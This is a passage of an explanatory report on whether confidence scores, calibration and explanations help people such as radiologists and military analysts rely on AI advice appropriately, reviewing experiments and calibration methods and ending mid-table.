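# Confidence scores and interpretable models as aids to trust in AI: evidence from radiology and defence

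## Trust, confidence scores and interpretable models

Artificial intelligence (AI) now gives advice on decisions for which a person remains responsible. In radiology, software searches medical images for abnormalities such as lung nodules or bleeding in the brain, and a doctor decides what goes into the report. In defence, software labels aircraft, vehicles or mines in sensor data, or proposes which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and an operator decides whether to act on it. The AI system that recommends a decision and the person who makes the final decision form a human-AI team.

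A person working with an AI system can go wrong by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. Researchers and developers often propose two remedies. One is to show a confidence score with each recommendation, which is a number or label that estimates how likely the recommendation is to be right. The other is to use an interpretable model, which is designed so that a person can follow the steps leading to its output. They hope that people who can see when or why an AI system errs will accept its good advice and reject its bad advice.

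Radiologists usually see an AI system's advice on or beside the scan. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes software that marks suspicious areas and supplies confidence or risk scores. Other systems move urgent scans up the worklist or flag regions the radiologist may have overlooked. Military operators might see something like the screen that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) designed, after consulting Australian Defence, for an experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. It displays a map with a search area and two uncrewed vehicles; figures for travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery; a 25-second countdown; and a window that recommends one vehicle. In some versions, the window also shows whether the system is "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

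### Trust and reliance

Trust is how far a person believes the AI's output is correct or useful for the task. Researchers measure this attitude with questionnaires. Reliance is whether the person acts on the AI's advice, which researchers measure from the person's decisions. People can rely on advice from a source they don't trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI when they should. Twenty of those experiments tested laypeople, so there is less evidence about professionals than the size of the literature suggests.

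Concern about people trusting automated systems too much or too little predates modern AI. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports that studies of computer decision aids in the 1980s already found users following clearly wrong advice, while investigators traced some accidents to operators who had trusted their control systems too little. Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust means trusting it less. The corresponding behaviours are over-reliance and under-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is the better guide.

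Trust calibration means matching one's trust to how reliable the AI is, both overall and case by case. Matching it case by case matters more. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. A user who knows this but cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones might accept a random 80% of them and reverse the rest. That user would be right on 68% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% for accepting every answer.

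Since advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, a decision with advice has four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Hit | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is incorrect** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

### Scoring the four outcomes

A plain count of these outcomes has a flaw. A doctor who accepts correct advice may have reached the same answer alone, in which case the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for two answers, one before the advice and one after it, and count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree. That gives two measures:

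- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

An experiment with dermatologists shows both. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The dermatologists then saw the AI's rating on the same kind of scale and could change their own. The researchers set the AI's advice to be right on 19 images and wrong on five, and told the dermatologists it was about 80% accurate. The 5,352 decisions were distributed as follows.

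| First answer | AI advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

When the dermatologists were initially wrong and the AI's advice was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%), a measure called relative AI reliance. When they were initially right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%), which is called relative self-reliance. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, whereas copying the AI would have raised it to 79%. Their trust ratings explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the advice.

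The 10% probably understates how much the advice influenced doctors. Küper and colleagues counted any slider position from 41 to 60 as wrong, whatever the lesion was. So a doctor who moved from 20 to 55 after the AI correctly pointed to cancer appears in the table among those who stuck with a wrong answer.

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people pick out a signal from noise, offers another way to score the same decisions. It separates a person's skill at telling good advice from bad from that person's general readiness to agree. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the person accepts. The false alarm rate is the share of incorrect advice that the person accepts. Then:

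d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1 and 16% becomes roughly −1. Someone who accepts 84% of the good advice and 50% of the bad has a d-prime of about 1 and a c of about −0.5. A d-prime of zero means the person accepts good and bad advice equally often. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it.

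Results depend heavily on which decisions go into the formulas. Tatasciore and colleagues use every decision, while *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses only those in which the person and the AI first disagreed. The dermatologists' table allows both calculations. Over all images, their final answers agreed with the AI for 70% of its correct advice and 56% of its incorrect advice (counting every wrong final answer after incorrect advice as acceptance), which gives a d-prime of 0.39 and a c of −0.35. Over the disagreements alone, the rates are 10% and 14%, d-prime is −0.22 and c is 1.17. The same doctors lean towards agreement in the first calculation and strongly against it in the second because, in most of the cases where they agreed with the AI, they had done so before seeing its advice. The negative d-prime should be interpreted cautiously, because a doctor who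 started on the right side of the slider only had to move into the middle to count as misled, while one who started on the wrong side had to cross the whole middle band to count as helped.

Reluctance of this kind is common, if usually milder. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes, and found that people adopted correct advice that contradicted them 34% of the time and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. Those rates correspond to a d-prime of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. But people also sometimes follow advice too readily. The radiology review reports a mammography experiment in which trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

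### What a confidence score means

Most AI systems that read images are classifiers, neural networks that assign an input to one of several categories. For each category the network computes a raw number, the logit. A function called softmax raises the constant e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by their total, so that the final values are positive and add up to 1. The largest value is the confidence score. If the logit for "malignant" is 2 and the logit for "benign" is 0, the score for "malignant" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88%. If a network has a single yes-or-no output, the sigmoid function converts its logit to a score between 0 and 1.

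This arithmetic doesn't ensure that answers marked 88% are right 88% of the time. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. They found that the networks of their day were poorly calibrated, and they attributed this to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, so training keeps pushing confidence up. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) still describes medical imaging models as frequently overconfident when they are wrong.

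The usual yardstick is expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, say 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. In each bin one takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right, ignoring its sign. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

expected calibration error = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

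Suppose a model reads 100 scans. On 60 of them its average confidence is 90%, but only 48 answers (80%) are right, a gap of 10 points. On the other 40 its average confidence is 60% and 24 answers are right, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error weights each gap by its share of the scans, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points. *MedJev* (2026) presents a medical image model with an error of 6.18% over 36,286 test examples sorted into fifteen bins. As in the invented example, the gap could be larger than that average among the answers with the highest confidence.

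The weighting also causes problems in image segmentation, where a model labels every point of a scan and most points are background. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) argues that expected calibration error is therefore insensitive to the few errors that matter clinically, and prefers a version that gives all bins equal weight.

Calibrated scores can also fail to show a doctor which answers to doubt. If a model is right on 62% of cases and gives every answer a confidence score of 62%, its expected calibration error is zero, but its scores don't separate likely errors from likely successes. *MedJev* does report such separation, with accuracy of 62.33% over all cases and 92.67% on the most confident 14.4%.

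Poorly calibrated confidence scores are often easy to correct. Temperature scaling, the method that Guo and colleagues recommend, divides all the logits by one constant, which developers choose using data held back from training. With a constant of 2, the logits 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the score drops from 88% to 73% while the answer stays the same. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same group on cervical cell samples, in which temperature scaling cut expected calibration error by 85 to 95%.

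### When the patients change

The repair holds only in conditions like those in which the developers made it. Suppose a hospital where 10% of patients have a disease uses a model with calibrated scores. Among 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and 900 are healthy. If 10 of the ill patients score 50%, then 10 of the healthy ones must too, because calibration requires that half the patients who score 50% are ill.

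When the same model is used in a screening programme where 1% have the disease, 100 of every 10,000 people are ill and 9,900 are healthy. If nothing else changes, 10 of the ill score 50%, as before. The healthy group is eleven times as large as before, so 110 healthy people also score 50%. The model still gives all 120 people a score of 50%, but only 10 of them, or about 8%, have the disease.

The assumption that nothing else changes means that the range of images from ill patients is the same in both places, as is the range from healthy patients. New scanners or milder cases would break this assumption, and the true figure could then be different.

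Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested how changes in prevalence affect calibration on 30 medical image tasks. Calibration error generally grew as the mix of categories moved away from the one in the development data, and temperature scaling did not fix it. Adding a correction for each category and weighting the adjustment by the expected share of patients in each did fix it, and this requires only an estimate of how common the disease is locally. Developers rarely readjust the scores, and only one of 53 papers that had used the same data since 2020 mentioned doing so. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) says that common methods of developing models still do not deal with the problem adequately.

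Softmax scores also add up to 100% for any image, including one unlike anything in the training data. A high score can therefore hide epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of relevant data.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

A doctor can use a confidence score to judge how far to believe an answer, but the score does not include the reasons for it. An interpretable model shows those reasons as part of how it reaches the answer. A simple one might add points for a lump's size, density and ragged edge, and recommend a biopsy above a certain total. A radiologist who thinks the edge is smooth can remove those points and check whether the model still recommends a biopsy. More complex models compare parts of an image with stored typical examples.

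Most neural networks cannot be interpreted in this way, because their output depends on a great many small calculations that have no meaning to a reader. Developers instead use a separate method to explain the output afterwards, which is called a post hoc explanation. The most common type in imaging is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the regions that most affected the output. It can show a radiologist that the model responded to the lower left lung, but may not show what it responded to there.

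Explanations also differ in what they show the reader. A local explanation marks the region of the image that led to the advice, while a prototype explanation shows a typical example from the training data alongside the case.

A post hoc explanation can be wrong when the advice is right, and it can look sensible when the advice is wrong. The radiology review cites a study of chest X-rays in which some saliency methods scored between 0.024 and 0.16 for locating the disease, where 1 is perfect. It also cites a randomised experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, and adding explanations did not undo the harm.

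Some evidence points the other way. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 online participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and showed half of them which words had influenced the AI's output. Relative AI reliance was 39% with the highlighted words and 30% without, a borderline significant difference, while relative self-reliance stayed near 70%. Average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.40 with the highlighting and 4.45 without on a seven-point scale. The participants were laypeople with little at stake, and the experimenters had picked the reviews so that half the advice was wrong.

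## The 2020 military proposal to show both reasons and uncertainty

An explanation can show what a model relied on, but not whether its training covered similar cases. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) therefore argued in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* that AI systems for high-stakes decisions should give both the reasons for their outputs and the uncertainty in them. They worked at IBM, universities, and British and American defence laboratories, in a joint research programme on future military coalitions. They offered an argument and an example but ran no experiment.

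The 2020 proposal concerns a coalition that forms quickly to meet a changing threat. Its AI systems would have to work on data unlike their training data. Nobody would have time to clean and label new data for retraining, conditions would change during the operation, and the enemy might tamper with sensor data. The software would run on small devices over an unreliable network, so the tools available to an analyst would change with place and time. Some of these tools would belong to allies, and the analyst might never have used them.

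People usually learn where a tool fails by using it, but this analyst has no time to do so. Tomsett and colleagues propose an alternative they call rapid trust calibration, in which the analyst quickly adjusts trust in each answer using what the system displays with it. Reasons matter all the more because the model is trained for a different task from the analyst's. A vision model learns to tell vehicle types apart by their looks, while the analyst wants to know how dangerous the enemy force is, and vehicles that look alike can have very different capabilities.

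### The camouflage example

In the example, an analyst watches enemy activity through a forward camera, and a neural network labels the type of each vehicle. For one vehicle, the explanation shows that the network relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy uses several patterns, none of them specific to one type of vehicle, so the label may well be wrong. An uncertainty estimate might not have revealed this problem, because the training images included the pattern.

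Another vehicle carries a pattern that the enemy has only just introduced. No training image resembles it, so the network outputs high epistemic uncertainty and the analyst knows not to trust the label. An explanation alone could mislead the analyst, because the features the network appears to use may mean nothing for such an unfamiliar image.

Tomsett and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived and overly simplified". In it, the explanation helps only because the analyst knows something about camouflage that the training data did not contain, and the uncertainty estimate is useful only if it is accurate.

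The 2020 proposal briefly applies the same reasoning to radiology. An explanation would let a radiologist compare the model's reasons with expert knowledge and spot the model's biases in each new case. Epistemic uncertainty would reveal gaps in the model's training, which the proposal considers inevitable when hospitals with different patients use the same model.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the thing itself, as with a coin toss. An image classifier should report it for a picture that resembles its training images but lacks the features that separate one category from another. More training data would not reduce this uncertainty, whereas the right kind of data does reduce epistemic uncertainty.

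An ordinary confidence score combines aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image, with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training data. Bayesian methods separate them by treating the network's internal weights as uncertain. The software draws several sets of weights that all fit the training data and runs the image through each. Suppose ten versions of the network each give a 50% chance that the image shows a tank. Their scores match, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If five versions give 95% and five give 5%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty is epistemic because the training data did not determine how to classify such an image.

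Evidential learning estimates epistemic uncertainty from a single run of the network. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each category, and these amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, a spread of possible probabilities over the categories. A common version adds 1 to each amount and sums the results. Each category's probability is its new amount divided by the total, and the epistemic uncertainty is the number of categories divided by the total, on a scale from 0 to 1.

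| Image | Evidence for tank | Evidence for truck | Probability of tank | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 18 | 0 | 95% | 0.1 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 9 | 9 | 50% | 0.1 |
| Unlike the training data | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 |

Neither method was ready for the field in 2020. Repeated sampling needs more computing power than the coalition's small devices would have. The evidential approach that Tomsett and colleagues favoured is harder to train, because it needs artificial examples of unfamiliar inputs to teach the network to output low evidence for them. The estimates are also hard to check, because they depend heavily on assumptions that developers make before seeing any data. Tomsett and colleagues also cited a survey that had found no systematic studies of how epistemic uncertainty affects people's decisions.

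### Whether confidence scores improve decisions

Most experiments have tested something simpler, ordinary confidence scores on familiar kinds of data. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), published six months before the proposal, reported one such experiment with 72 online participants. They read profiles from the 1994 US census and guessed whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice profiles they judged 40 more, first alone and then by choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Some saw the AI's calibrated confidence score in the form "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one".

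Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see the scores switched about equally often at every level of confidence. Zhang and colleagues call this better trust calibration, though in this report's terms they measured reliance.

Final accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was right on 75% of the profiles and the participants, alone, on 65%. The AI was more accurate even where its confidence was lowest, so when it and a participant disagreed on a yes-or-no question, the AI was more likely to be right. A low score gave participants good reason to doubt the advice, but their own judgment was on average even less accurate. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status, the most informative attribute, from the AI. That made little difference, perhaps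 because the AI lost only about one percentage point of accuracy.

This weakens the case for scores less than it may seem to, because a score is more likely to help a person whose errors differ from the AI's. The participants mostly struggled with the same profiles as the AI, whereas Tomsett's analyst knows something useful about camouflage.

Showing the AI's reasons worked less well in a second experiment, where nine participants saw a bar chart of how far each attribute had pushed the AI's answer up or down. They switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low, and their accuracy did not improve. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but a newer experiment had a similar result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more confident after seeing explanations but were no more accurate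 than with the AI's prediction alone.

Neither of these experiments tested the pair that Tomsett and colleagues had proposed. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, did so with 112 online participants and an updated version of the census task. Confidence information was enough to improve accuracy, and explanations improved people's understanding of the model. That supports part of the proposal, since a better understanding might pay off later, on cases unlike these. It gives no sign that reasons improve the decision at hand. (An experiment with operators of simulated uncrewed vehicles also varied reasons and confidence separately.)

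### Scores that are too high or too low

All this assumes that the scores are about right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when they are not. They asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

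After ten practice photographs without feedback, most people thought the AI's confidence scores were appropriate. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that its scores were too low, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that its scores were too high. The others probably could not have known better, since they had only their own answers to check against.

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new people. This time they told participants at the start whether the AI was underconfident, overconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those shown mismatched scores now recognised the problem. The table gives the results for the 30 photographs after practice, with gains in percentage points over participants' first answers.

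| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no warning | Advice adopted, with warning and feedback | Accuracy gain, no warning | Accuracy gain, with warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 | 8.0 |

The warning about overconfidence made people rely on the AI too little. They adopted its advice much less often than people whose AI had confidence scores that matched its accuracy, and they gained hardly more than people who got no warning. Their trust in the AI's predictions also fell, from 5.2 to 4.4 on the questionnaire, although its accuracy had not changed. They seem to have concluded that an AI with inflated scores must also be bad at recognising cities. Li and colleagues matched confidence to accuracy only on average, which is a looser standard than a calibrated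 score.

Practice with feedback can teach people to correct for bad confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged over 50 rounds whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only clue. Participants with an overconfident AI were right 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten.

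Another group saw reversed scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. The group's accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its participants still scored 60% or lower over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The conditions favoured learning, because feedback was immediate and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was cancer, and Tomsett's analyst may never learn whether the AI was right.

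### Calibrated scores that still mislead

Even a perfectly calibrated score can lead a sensible person to the wrong decision. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) study yes-or-no decisions. They call a person rational if more confidence, whether the person's own or the AI's, never turns a yes into a no. A rational doctor who would treat a patient when she and the AI are both 70% sure would also treat at 80%. The authors prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI's scores are perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative, yet every rational strategy does worse than the best possible one.

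In an invented example, a doctor and an AI examine 100 scans for cancer. For each scan, the doctor either suspects cancer or does not, and the AI gives a cancer score of 20% or 60%. Old scars raise both the doctor's suspicion and the AI's score, so many of the scans that the doctor finds suspicious and the AI scores at 60% are harmless.

| | AI score 20% | AI score 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor not suspicious** | 50 scans, 4 cancers (8%) | 20 scans, 18 cancers (90%) |
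| **Doctor suspicious** | 10 scans, 8 cancers (80%) | 20 scans, 6 cancers (30%) |

The scores are calibrated. Of the 60 scans with the low score, 12 (20%) show cancer, and of the 40 with the high score, 24 (60%) do. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, since 47% of the suspicious scans show cancer, compared with 31% of the others.

The best strategy is to diagnose cancer only in the two cells where it is likely (80% and 90%), which gives the right answer on 86 scans. But this requires a suspicious doctor to diagnose cancer when the AI's score is low and rule it out when the score is high. A doctor who treats a higher score as stronger evidence of cancer will not do this. Such a doctor does best by diagnosing cancer unless both the AI's score and the doctor's own suspicion are low, which is right on 78 scans. That is still better than following the AI alone (72) or the doctor's suspicion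 alone (62).

This problem disappears if the AI's scores are aligned with the doctor's confidence. Alignment means that the chance of cancer never falls when the doctor's confidence and the AI's score each rise or stay the same. In the table, the chance of cancer instead falls from 90% to 30% when the doctor becomes suspicious and the AI's score stays at 60%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that under perfect alignment some rational strategy is also the best possible one, and that small departures from alignment do little harm. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a misalignment of 2 percentage points lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

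Developers can align scores by calibrating them separately for each level of the person's confidence, a technique called multicalibration. In the example, the AI would show a suspicious doctor 80% where it now shows 20%, and 30% where it now shows 60%. A doctor who is not suspicious would see 8% and 90% respectively. Anyone who followed these scores would be right on 86 scans. However, the software must record the doctor's own judgement before it can show a score.

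"Rational" has a narrow meaning here, because a doctor who had seen the table would reverse the usual reading of the score without being irrational. The theorem matters in practice only if people fail to discover such reversals. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, 44% of people failed with reversed scores, which suggests that many would. The doctor's task would be harder still, because the reversal in the table applies only when the doctor is suspicious.

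### Tests of alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for the effect in an existing dataset of 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone on only one task, recognising cities, which had the best-aligned scores. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so the researchers then ran an experiment.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, recruited 703 people for a card game, 302 of them only to supply data for adjusting the AI's scores. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's calibrated estimate and could change their guess. In one group the game skewed the visible cards towards the AI's estimate, so players tended to share its errors and alignment was poor.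 In two other groups it skewed the cards the other way or not at all, and alignment was better.

When players' first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. When the first guess was already the best one, they ended on it 1 or 2 points less often.

The 15-point figure probably overstates the effect of alignment. Players who share the AI's errors rarely get a second opinion that differs from their own, so the AI has fewer chances to correct them. A fourth group, which allows a fairer comparison, saw cards chosen in the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but with scores that the researchers had realigned by multicalibration. The largest misalignment fell from 20 points to 12, and players made the best guess about 2 points more often, whatever their first guess. The evidence for this gain was strong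 when the first guess had been the best one, but weak otherwise.

The theorem explains little of the difference between groups because, according to Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, the best result a rational player could achieve was almost the same in every group. Alignment may instead have made a good strategy easier to find. Measured calibration error was lower in the poorly aligned group than in the two better-aligned ones, so a developer who checked only calibration would have wrongly preferred the poorly aligned scores.

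*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) examines how alignment affects learning. Someone with four levels of confidence, facing an AI with 13 possible scores, may have to learn what to do in 52 combinations. Under perfect alignment, that person needs to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. The researchers ran learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. In seven of the eight datasets, algorithms that looked for cut-offs made fewer serious mistakes than one that learned each combination separately. Whether people would also learn faster this way remains untested.

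A further experiment suggests that people can sometimes learn more from less accurate confidence scores. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, then worked without it. During practice, one group saw calibrated scores, which were mostly close to 0 or 100%, another saw scores that were too cautious given the AI's accuracy, and a third saw only the AI's labels. The novices were overconfident at first, and only those who had seen the cautious scores became better calibrated. Accuracy in classifying the cells rose by 3 to 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

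## Chest X-rays read with confidence levels and two kinds of explanation

Most of the people in those experiments had no training in the task. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues instead studied physicians doing a routine hospital task, reading chest X-rays, and gave them a confidence score together with an explanation. The Radiological Society of North America published the results in its journal *Radiology* in November 2024.

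The researchers recruited 220 physicians in the United States. Of these, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Three-quarters of the group were residents, who are still training in their specialty.

Each physician read eight cases on a website. Each case began with a short note on the patient, such as a 63-year-old man who had come to the emergency department with a cough. The physician looked at the X-ray and then called up advice from ChestAId, which the researchers introduced as an AI tool about as good as experts. The tool was fictional, and radiologists had written all the advice beforehand. Each physician received correct advice on six randomly chosen cases and incorrect advice on the other two. The physician could accept the suggested diagnosis, edit it, or discard it and write a new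 one.

Each piece of advice came with an explanation and a confidence score between 65% and 94%. Some physicians always saw local explanations, which were boxes drawn on the X-ray, and the others always saw prototype explanations. For the man with the cough, who had pneumonia in the upper right lung, the first group saw a box around that area. The second group saw another patient's X-ray with the same kind of pneumonia, and a note that the AI had found the two images similar.

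### Accuracy with correct and incorrect advice

The table gives the share of readings in which the physician's final diagnosis was right.

| | Local explanation | Prototype explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice** | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| **Incorrect advice** | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| **All advice** | 75.7% (586 of 774) | 70.7% (679 of 961) |

When the AI's advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes had an error rate of 7.2%, compared with 14.7% for those who saw prototypes. When the advice was incorrect, both groups did about as badly as the trainees in the mammography experiment on automation bias, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

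About 75% of the advice was correct, so anyone who copied it every time would have been right about 75% of the time. Physicians who saw boxes did no better than that, and those who saw prototypes did 4 to 5 points worse.

Each X-ray appeared with correct advice for some physicians and incorrect advice for others, so harder images do not explain the gap in accuracy between the two. One patient had a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. Of the physicians whose advice from ChestAId identified the hernia and marked it with a box, 71 of 73 got the diagnosis right, compared with 5 of 23 whose advice was that the X-ray was normal.

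Two of the eight cases, the hernia and a rib fracture, account for much of the advantage of local explanations. With correct advice, 64% of physicians diagnosed the fracture when they saw a box and 46% when they saw a prototype. Over the other six cases, accuracy with correct advice was 96.6% with boxes and 92.9% with prototypes, so the gap shrinks from 7.5 points to 3.7. Physicians can easily overlook a cracked rib, and a box shows them where it is, which a picture of another patient's rib can't do.

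Every physician saw one kind of explanation or the other, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than none. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), the earlier experiment from which Prinster and colleagues took their eight cases and the advice, allows a rough comparison. It presented the advice to 265 physicians without any explanation. There too, each physician received six correct pieces of advice and two incorrect ones. Among the radiologists, 28% went wrong both times the advice was wrong, and 28% rejected it both times. For the other physicians, the figures were 42% and 17%.

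Those shares imply that radiologists in 2021 were right on about 50% of the cases with incorrect advice, and other physicians on about 38%. The physicians in Prinster's experiment were right on about 25%. Explanations may have made the wrong advice more convincing, but the two experiments differed in other ways. For instance, the website in Prinster's experiment filled in the AI's diagnosis in advance, so agreeing took less effort than disagreeing.

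### Simple trust

Prinster and colleagues suggest that the boxes worked by making physicians quicker to agree. They measured what they call simple trust, which is how far a physician's final diagnosis agreed with or departed from the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering it. On such a scale, a physician who fully adopts the advice would score 10 after 10 seconds and 4 after 25 seconds. One who completely rejects it after 10 seconds would score −10, and a slow decision either way would score near zero.

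Despite its name, simple trust is a form of reliance, and Prinster and colleagues also call it "reliance without verification". Unlike simple trust, the physicians' attitudes were similar with either kind of explanation. They rated the advice about equally useful and were about equally confident in their diagnoses.

Simple trust was higher with local explanations, whether the advice was correct or incorrect. Quick agreement with correct advice reduces under-reliance, and the accuracy figures support this. Quick agreement with incorrect advice is over-reliance, but the accuracy figures for incorrect advice are inconclusive because they come from only 429 readings. A simple calculation that treats those readings as independent gives a range for the effect of boxes on accuracy, compared with prototypes, from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 6.

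A physician can also check the advice and still agree quickly. A box shows the physician where to look, and looking there takes less time than comparing two X-rays. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with a box and 23 on advice with a prototype, and easier checking could explain that difference. The stronger evidence is that they spent about as long on incorrect advice as on correct advice. If they had been checking effectively, the incorrect advice should have slowed them down.

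Signal detection theory helps to separate readiness to agree with advice, measured by c, from the ability to tell good advice from bad, measured by d-prime. If boxes only made people readier to agree, c would fall and d-prime would stay the same. When every wrong diagnosis after incorrect advice is counted as acceptance, c was −1.09 with boxes and −0.85 with prototypes, and d-prime was 0.74 with boxes and 0.41 with prototypes. So physicians with boxes leaned further towards agreement, and may also have been somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, though the difference in d-prime could be due to chance.

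Both groups agreed far more readily than Küper and colleagues' dermatologists (c of −0.35), who had to record a rating before they saw any advice. Prinster's physicians looked at the X-ray first but recorded no diagnosis, so they were free to move towards the advice. Without that first diagnosis, we also can't tell from these data how often advice changed a physician's mind.

The radiologists did sense that some of the advice was poor. They rated incorrect advice 1.2 points less useful than correct advice on a scale from −4 to 4, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower.

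EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports on a prospective study of four commercial AI products. They cut reading times by 6 to 17 seconds per case for some radiologists, but accuracy did not improve and false positives increased.

### A confidence score drawn at random

Prinster and colleagues found that the benefit of boxes over prototypes also depended on the stated confidence and the physician's specialty, but only when the advice was correct. The table converts their estimates into odds ratios. Each ratio is the odds of a right diagnosis (right answers divided by wrong ones) with a box, divided by the same odds with a prototype. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

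| | Low confidence (65–79%) | High confidence (80–94%) |
|---|---|---|
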